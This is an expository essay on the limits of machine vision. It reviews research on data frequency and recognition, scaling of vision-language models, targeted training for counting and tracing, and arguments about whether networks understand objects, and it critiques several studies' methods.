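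Udandarao and colleagues mainly studied how recognition depends on the number of times a thing occurs in the training data. They counted 4,029 objects, scenes and activities in collections of up to 400 million captioned images. An occurrence counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging program found the thing in the picture. Across 34 models, performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

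accuracy = α + β·log₁₀(f).

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of percentage points, β. If β were 8 and a model recognised 40% of the pictures of something that appeared 1,000 times in its training data, it would reach 48% after 10,000 examples and 80% only after 100 million. More than two-thirds of the things on the list hardly ever appeared. The counts were similar across collections, so gathering another from the web would add few examples of the rare things.

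Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 pictures of 290 rare things, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet. Shubham Parashar and colleagues independently found that CLIP does worse on rare things.

Rarity may not be the only reason models recognise some things poorly. A tropical kingbird is rare on the web, but it also looks much like other kingbirds and would be hard to recognise even with many examples. The relationship between frequency and accuracy still held for models trained on 30 million artificial pictures with a very different mix of subjects, which weakens this objection. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 additional points on rare things, so the gap was narrowing.

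### Larger models and basic perception

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores did not improve steadily with model size. The study tested 20 models on ten kinds of multiple-choice task for young children, such as reading a clock, finding a hidden figure and following a line entwined with others. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.3. The table gives the results for three families of open models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

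| Family | Score by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4), 38.6 (8), 36.3 (30) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4), 30.3 (8), 34.1 (14), 33.8 (38) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 23.8 (8), 30.1 (72), 29.8 (110) |

Wang and colleagues call this a "Scaling Law Paradox". They suggest that a more powerful language model overinterprets simple pictures and adds plausible details that are not there.

The evidence for a paradox is weak. With 500 questions, chance can move a score by about four points in either direction, which is more than the drop from Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter model to its 30-billion-parameter model. The larger model also has a mixture-of-experts design and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time (Qwen, 2025), so in that respect it is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model.

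Scaling curves don't predict steady gains in the score. With an exponent b of 0.1 and c = 0, nine times as many parameters would lower LLaVA-NeXT's error from 76% to 61%. The error fell only to 70%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.04, and it didn't fall further when the model grew to 110 billion parameters.

Most of the parameters added in larger models are also in the part that processes language. The Qwen3-VL encoders that Hong and colleagues examined have 302 and 411 million parameters, while the complete models in the family have between 2 and 235 billion. Hong and colleagues trained probes to predict the next dot on a path and found little difference between the two encoders, or between two Gemma 4 encoders with 151 and 545 million parameters. But even the Gemma encoders differ in size by a factor of only 3.6. All four are far smaller than the 22-billion-parameter vision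 transformer that had an unusually human-like shape bias, so these experiments don't show whether a much larger encoder would follow lines better.

KidVis scores rose much more between generations than within the open families, from 40.1 for GPT-4o to 67.3 for GPT-5. It is unclear from the scores whether size, data or training caused the increase.

### Training a missing skill

Large general image collections may contain few pictures that require counting or tracing, so a small amount of special training could help more than a large amount of ordinary data, especially when the model already has the information but does not use it. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) finds such unused information in counting. In 10,800 artificial pictures, information about the number of objects was available early in the vision encoders, and the differences between models arose mostly later, when the language model produced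 the answer.

In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), further training on just 800 computer-generated examples raised a model's accuracy on a task of counting by colour from 3.0% to 68.6%, compared with 93.3% for people. The training changed only the language model, and a probe on the numbers reaching it had already scored 65.0%, so the model had apparently learned to use information it had been receiving before. Accuracy was still 66.8% when the pictures also showed coordinate axes, which had not appeared in training. The improvement carried over only partly to related colour tasks.

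Other results suggest that the skill transfers to similar pictures and much less to different ones. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen models to count the legs of simple drawn birds and four-legged animals, then tested them on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures. Accuracy on the animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but gains on other altered objects were smaller and inconsistent. The models may have learned to give unusual numbers for animals, a shortcut like the one suspected in the case of the three-legged ostrich. Learning to count whatever was visible should have improved their counts of a logo's stripes as well.

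How a model counts seems to affect how well its counting transfers to new kinds of pictures. *Getting to the Point* (2026) tested models on pictures containing up to twice as many objects as in training. Models trained to point to each object while counting usually did better than models trained to give only the number, and the advantage also appeared on real photographs. Pointing makes the model handle each object separately, which works for any number of objects, whereas a model that gives only the total can rely on how crowded pictures with that total tend to look.

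*Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that training a model to count also improved its results on general tests of visual reasoning. Similar training of the same model in naming colours and shapes did not have this effect, so the improvement seems to come from counting rather than from extra training in general. This conflicts somewhat with the leg-counting result, though a general test may contain many questions that involve counting.

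There is less evidence on line tracing, and it looks worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on children's puzzles, its overall score rose but its accuracy at following lines and paths fell slightly. *TurtleAI* (2026) covers a related skill, writing a program that reproduces a line drawing. Special training consistently helped with the original drawings. On versions of the same figures that people redrew by hand, the training helped a model with 72 billion parameters only a little, but it helped two weaker models noticeably. After the training, the Qwen models were also worse at ordinary programming.

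*SIMIT* (2026) measured transfer more broadly by training a model on artificial examples for one test and then testing it on others. The average gain was 4.3% on tests from the same domain and 0.5% on tests from other domains. Developers could still cover many skills by training on each one, but a user may always ask for a skill that the training did not cover.

### Objectives and tools

A model's score can rise because of more data of the same kind, different data, a new training objective or added tools, and new models often combine several of these changes. A few comparisons keep most of them fixed.

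*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) compares two training objectives on the same artificial pictures of measuring instruments, so the difference in results comes from the objective. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the given answers, greatly improved its reading of artificial instruments but made it worse with real ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.9% to 35.2% on artificial instruments and from 14.6% to 19.7% on real ones. In the leg-counting experiment, however, supervised training helped the smaller model more than reinforcement learning did.

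A new training objective can also change how quickly models improve with scale. *Model Steering* (2025) trains CLIP models with guidance from an existing model and finds that their ImageNet error falls faster than OpenCLIP's as compute increases. But the guiding model was trained on 400 million captioned images, so the new models benefited indirectly from that data as well as from the objective.

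The kind of data may also affect the exponent, b. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) argues mathematically that b is smaller when the data are more redundant. On this account, a more varied collection would make each additional image more useful. This fits the finding about CLIP's robustness. It also means the scaling curve for one collection cannot show how well a model would do if trained on a different collection of the same size.

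The effect of tools is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can test the same network with and without them. Three Qwen3.5 models scored between 30% and 35% on BabyVision without tools, and between 38% and 45% when they could write and run code. Their weights were unchanged, so the extra 6 to 10 points came from the code and not from better perception by the networks.

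## Arguments about whether understanding is missing

Researchers mostly agree that a video model is wrong to stop predicting a ball that has rolled behind a screen, but they disagree about the remedy. Some think these models lack structure, such as a notion of objects and causes. Others expect more data and computation to supply it. A third group blames the way networks process a whole picture at once, without choosing where to look. A fourth group argues that the word "understanding" adds nothing to a full account of what a system can do. This last view is harder to test than the other three, which lead to predictions that could turn out wrong.

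### Missing structure

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and colleagues listed abilities they thought machines would need. They called the first set "start-up software" because people have these abilities early in development. It includes an intuitive physics, which babies use to track objects and discount impossible movements, and an intuitive psychology, the knowledge that other people have goals and beliefs. Someone with these abilities learns new tasks faster, because physics works the same way in all of them. They also listed the abilities to build models of causes and to assemble new ideas from familiar parts.

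*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), by Klaus Greff and colleagues, focuses on objects. In this account, a network has to form separate entities from raw input, keep the information about each one apart, and combine the entities to draw new conclusions. A network that has learned about red squares and blue circles could then handle a blue square, even if it had never seen one. Greff and colleagues looked for design choices that would lead a network to form objects itself, rather than programming the objects in.

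Other researchers emphasise causes. Mitchell (2023) argued in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* that people have mental models of what causes events, while current AI seems to lack them. Such a model lets a driver work out what would have happened if the car had not stopped in time. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, wants machines to have a "world model" that predicts the result of an action, so that they can plan. Brown University (2026) reported that he regards large language models as essentially a dead end.

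LeCun also rejects models that generate video. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he argued that predicting the next word is manageable but predicting every pixel of the next frame is not, because most of what happens in the physical world is unpredictable. For example, a model of a windy street would have to predict every leaf. His alternative, which V-JEPA uses, is to predict an abstract description that omits such details. LeCun therefore expects a network to learn the missing structure from data, given the right training objective.

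The first position would be weakened if a network without built-in objects kept track of hidden things as well as people do. DINOv2 learned which patches belong together without built-in slots, so ordinary training can produce some object structure. But one version of V-JEPA 2 soon lost track of a moving ball that had disappeared. That result is also a problem for LeCun, since V-JEPA already predicts abstract descriptions. Yet brief training on balls in boxes largely repaired a similar failure, which suggests that the cause was a lack of suitable data rather than the lack of a special mechanism.

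### More data and computation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of AI that general methods work best in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers first programmed in human knowledge, but large-scale search or learning later did much better. Sutton saw the same pattern in vision. Early programs looked for edges or for "generalized cylinders", the kind of shape that Marr used in his 3-D models, and modern networks have neither built in. Sutton advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space and objects, and to build in only methods that can discover such things.

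The vision transformer fits this argument well. It dropped even the convolutions that Sutton listed among the few remaining assumptions, and with enough data it overtook convolutional networks. But people still chose ImageNet's categories, wrote the captions that CLIP learned from and designed the training objectives. Learned descriptions of objects have outperformed hand-built ones, but it does not follow that every training objective will lead to the same knowledge.

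Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave a reason why it might. They proposed that networks trained on different data are converging on one statistical model of reality, because fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few. In an idealised version of their argument, a network learns to make the similarity of two things a and b equal to

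K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))],

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur close together in time. If a mug is present in 10% of moments, a desk in 20% and both in 8%, the ratio is 0.08/0.02 = 4, so the two occur together four times as often as unrelated things would. If every picture corresponded to exactly one sentence and every sentence to one picture, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and text. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities.

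Real captions do not meet this condition. "A mug on a desk" fits photographs with the handle on the left or the right, so a model cannot learn where the handle is from such captions, however many it is given. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that image and text models can share only the information that both images and text contain.

To measure convergence between vision and language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar and the ten whose captions a language model treated as most similar. The score is the average fraction of pictures that the two lists share. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared pictures out of ten. Random lists would score about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 reflected weak agreement or strong agreement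 obscured by noise.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with more pictures to choose from. One pair of models scored 0.135 with 1,024 pictures but only 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement. In a large collection, a vision model can match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make, so their lists of closest matches differ. When each list covered 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but not finer detail. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement improves with stronger language models, but that this improvement levels off for recent ones.

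*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides newer evidence for convergence. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's internal numbers that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation approximately matches these directions between vision and language models. Rotating a word's direction from a text-only model and adding it to some image patches in a vision-language model changed the object the model reported there. This shows that the models use the shared directions. However, a vision-language model usually contains a language model trained on text, so some of the match is unsurprising. The effect also concerns the names of objects, which are the sort of broad category that Koepke and colleagues found to be shared.

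Two networks can agree with each other and both be wrong. If both tell mugs from bowls by the surface they sit on, they would agree perfectly but both fail on a mug on a cloth.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the second position more directly. The researchers gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction for tasks it had not been trained to do. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and move a dot through a maze. It scored 0.77 on edge detection, while a specialist model scored 0.90. Veo 3's score was lower partly because it drew real edges that the human annotators had left out. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, while its predecessor, released about half a year earlier, solved 14%.

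Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would solve 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or 78%, of them within ten attempts. Veo 3 did worse than guessing when it had to work out from an example that an object should be rotated or reflected. More attempts would not correct this consistent error, though a later model might.

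If errors stopped falling no matter how much varied data and computation developers added, that would count against the second position. BlindTest scores have risen steeply, which supports it, though developers changed more than scale. Koepke and colleagues found a levelling-off, which counts against the idea that vision and language will converge completely. Neither result refutes Sutton, who described what happens over decades and set no date by which machines should perceive objects as people do.

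### Passive input

John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University in Canada, has long argued that the defect lies in how machines take in information. In *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016), Tsotsos wrote that a passive system cannot control what it senses, when or for what purpose, "no matter how much data is collected". It therefore has little chance to form a hypothesis and then look for evidence about it. *Visual Attention and its Intimate Links to Spatial Cognition* (2018) repeats the argument and applies it to any agent that has to act with a purpose.

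The idea goes back to the 1980s, when researchers showed that some problems with no unique solution for a passive observer become solvable for one who can control the camera. Distance is a simple example. A mug of width W at distance Z appears in the image with a width of

w = fW/Z,

where f is a constant of the camera. A mug twice as wide and twice as far away looks the same. But if the camera moves sideways by a known distance B, the mug shifts in the image by fB/Z, which gives Z, and then the first equation gives W. A network that watched a video from a moving camera could do the same calculation if it knew the movement. It would not need to have chosen the movement itself, so this argument favours several views over one more than it favours active over passive vision.

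People do choose their views when they can. In *The Psychophysics of Human Three-Dimensional Active Visuospatial Problem-Solving* (2023), volunteers had to decide whether two unfamiliar solid objects were the same, and did "a great deal of 'looking'" to solve the problem. This shows how people do the task when they can move freely. Testing whether they need to choose their views would require a comparison with people who see the same views without choosing them.

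Choosing where to look can also cause people to miss things. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the lung nodules they missed on chest X-rays. A network that encodes every patch of an image cannot miss a nodule this way, although it can lose the detail later.

If passive input is the defect, models should improve when they can look again, and models that encode a picture only once should stay bad at tasks such as tracing. The first prediction has some support. Claude Fable 5 did far better on ActiveVision when it worked as a coding agent and opened images about 19 times per question. But it also ran measuring programs about 20 times per question, so the gain may come from the measuring. Letting the model enlarge parts of the picture without running other code would show how much looking again helps on its own.

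The second prediction has held up less well. Gemini 3 Flash could follow most of the wires in the experiment by Hong and colleagues, though those wires did not cross. Tsotsos also predicted, in Nautilus' *Computers and Humans 'See' Differently. Does It Matter?*, that "the wall is coming" for systems that learn so differently from people. The article dates from about 2019, and machine vision has improved greatly since then. Such a limit could still exist, but the prediction is hard to check because Tsotsos did not specify a date or a task.

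### Is the word needed?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do. The fourth position treats understanding the same way. It holds that once researchers know a model can name a mug, track it when it moves behind a laptop and tell whether it is full, but can't count the mugs on a crowded shelf, they gain nothing by asking whether it "really" understands mugs.

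Recent philosophy offers a milder version. *Machine understanding* (2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and asks researchers to specify all three. "Does the model understand this photograph?" might become "Can the model, without tools, predict which of these boxes will fall?" Researchers can then keep the word "understanding" but tie it to something they can test. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa said there was "definitely no consensus" about what understanding means, and the philosopher Cheryl Chen said that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. A defender of the fourth position would ask what a system embedded in that way could do that ChatGPT can't. If there is an answer, researchers can test for that ability directly.

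This position would be hard to defend if knowing how a system works internally let people predict failures that its record of abilities did not. The crash in Tempe comes close to such a case. An engineer who knew how Uber's software responded to a change of label could have foreseen trouble with any moving object that was hard to classify, even if thousands of earlier drives had gone well. A defender could rightly reply that a full account of the system's abilities would have included that situation, but testers only ever have a sample, and they need some idea of how a system works to judge what it will do outside that sample. The fourth position therefore seems right about the word "understanding", but it is still necessary to find out how a system reaches its answers.

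### Performance and competence

A failed test may be due to the test rather than the system. To address this, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats, which shows that they do know something about gravity even though their hands are clumsy.

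Firestone recommended making comparisons between people and machines fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. In an experiment that took the first approach, researchers altered pictures to fool networks that received them through a model of the human retina. The alterations that succeeded added visible dog-like features to a picture of a cat, and people who saw the result briefly also tended to call it a dog.

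Some machine failures remain after such adjustments. In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. Firestone considered whether the comparison had favored people. Sharper eyesight did not explain their success, they chose between the same two answers as the networks, and nobody had tailored the shapes to them. Ducklings can also learn a similar task. Firestone concluded that these networks probably lacked the competence, though this conclusion applies to the designs in that experiment and not to every later network.

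People can judge a human error differently from the same error by a machine. In 2015, people online disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph. Some saw it as blue and black, which it was, and others as white and gold. The lighting in the photograph is ambiguous, and a viewer who takes the dress to be in bluish shade discounts the blue and sees white. Nobody concluded that these viewers lacked colour vision, since they would name the colours correctly if they saw the dress in daylight. Their mistake came from a useful ability to correct for the light. If only a network had made this mistake, critics could easily have cited it as proof that machines do not perceive colour.

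The distinction between performance and competence shouldn't be used to explain away every failure. Wiedemer and colleagues cite Firestone in support of treating Veo 3's results as a lower bound on its abilities, because a better prompt might bring out more. That is reasonable for a maze the model failed once, but it can't be a general rule, because a success may also overstate competence, as when Gemini assigned the newspaper to the right bin by elimination. Firestone asked researchers to name the limitation that hid the ability and then remove it. For some purposes, such as a car's recognition of pedestrians, only performance matters.

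### Models with equal scores

Standard tests can also fail to distinguish between models that behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models that do equally well on test data like the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained the same image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures but differed much more on altered ones, such as pixelated photographs.

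For example, the program that tells mugs from bowls computes z = u·h + v·b, where h represents the handle and b the surface. Each training step changes v by twice as much as u. Suppose training stops when u + 2v reaches 10.

| | Starting u and v | Final u and v | z for a mug on a desk | z for a mug on a cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0 and 0 | 2 and 4 | 10 | −6 ("bowl") |
| Second run | 9 and −2 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 ("mug") |

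Both runs use the same data and end with the same error. The starting weights alone determine whether the program relies on the handle. Real networks start with small random weights, but they have millions of them, and many combinations fit the training data.

Because of underspecification, "Does this kind of network understand objects?" is a poor question, since the answer may differ between two copies of one network. Underspecification also explains why the first two positions are less opposed than they sound, since built-in structure and more varied data both rule out some of the models that fit the data. Huh and colleagues relied on the effect of varied data when they argued that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few. Adding mugs on cloths to the data would rule out the first run's result, but a program that relied on some other coincidence could still fit.

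### One wrong pixel in a square

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, tried to build a test that networks could not solve from local cues. They filled an N by N grid with random black and white pixels and drew the outline of a square in the middle, with sides N/2 pixels long. The outline was one pixel thick and all one colour. In half of the pictures, they then switched one pixel of the outline to the opposite colour. The networks had to tell the closed squares from the broken ones.

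Most of the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, and Peng and colleagues trained them further on 5,000 to 40,000 pictures of each kind. Accuracy was almost perfect on small pictures but fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, beyond a certain size. The table gives the size N from which even the best of five training runs stayed below 70% accuracy.

| Pictures of each kind | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
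|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53 | 80 | 120 | 181 |
| ResNet-50 | 61 | 92 | 149 | 209 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 37 | 50 | 65 | 89 |
| Largest vision transformer | 44 | 50 | 69 | 68 |

Peng and colleagues concluded that more data and larger models only delay the collapse, and that current designs can't form a concept of the whole square. Their theory uses "syntactic distance", the smallest difference between the instructions for turning one thing into another and those for turning it back. Turning a coin over takes the same instruction both ways, so the distance between heads and tails is zero. Turning ice into water takes heating and the reverse takes cooling, so the distance is positive, and an outside observer can tell the two apart with a thermometer. Closed and broken squares have a distance of zero because "flip this pixel" is the same instruction in both directions. Peng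 and colleagues infer that local cues can't reliably separate them.

The inference fails because the distance depends on which instructions are allowed. If the instructions are "make this pixel black" and "make this pixel white", the two directions differ and the distance is 1, as a theorem in the same paper implies. If flipping is allowed, any two black-and-white pictures of equal size have a distance of zero, because flipping every pixel in which they differ turns each into the other. The ResNets distinguished pure noise from a closed square with an accuracy of at least 99.9%, although the distance between those is also zero, so a distance of zero does not predict that a task is hard.

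Nor does the task require a grasp of the whole. The square is always in the same place, so a break is simply a pixel on a known line that differs from its neighbours. A very small network could find it. For N = 200 the outline has 396 pixels. If S is the number of white ones, S is 0 or 396 for a closed square and 1 or 395 for a broken one. Then

max(0, S − 395) + max(0, 1 − S)

is 1 for every closed square and 0 for every broken one. Neural networks are made of sums and maximums like these. The tested networks therefore failed to learn a rule that networks can represent, which is a finding about their training and not a limit on what such systems can compute.

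Changing the picture size, N, also changed how large the wrong pixel appeared in the networks' input, because Peng and colleagues first enlarged nearly all the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. The wrong pixel became a block about 11 pixels wide at N = 20, but was barely more than one pixel wide at N = 200. The networks may have failed because it became too small. This cannot be the whole explanation, since a transformer that received the original pixels without enlargement failed even earlier, at N = 34, but that network was small and had not been trained on other pictures beforehand. The claim that accuracy never recovers also has little support in the best case, ResNet-50, because its accuracy collapsed at N = 209 and the tests stopped at N = 220.

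Peng and colleagues did not test people. A person would probably find the wrong pixel at N = 200 if they could enlarge the picture and follow the outline, but would probably miss it if they saw the picture for a second on an ordinary screen, where a pixel is about a quarter of a millimetre wide. With a fixed viewing time, people would also end up guessing once the picture was large enough, and nobody would conclude that they can't see squares. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against this kind of comparison, in which critics hold machines to an inflated idea of what people can do.

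Most people would also call the broken figure a square with a speck on it. The near-perfect results on squares against pure noise are better evidence about whether the ResNets detect the square, and the visual anagrams are a better test of whether networks combine parts into a whole. The experiment does show that standard networks can become unreliable at finding very small defects, which matters for inspecting machine parts or scans. Peng and colleagues could test the concept of a closed outline by thickening the outline and widening the gap in proportion to the picture, so that the gap stayed equally visible at every size. If accuracy still collapsed, the size of the gap could no longer explain it.
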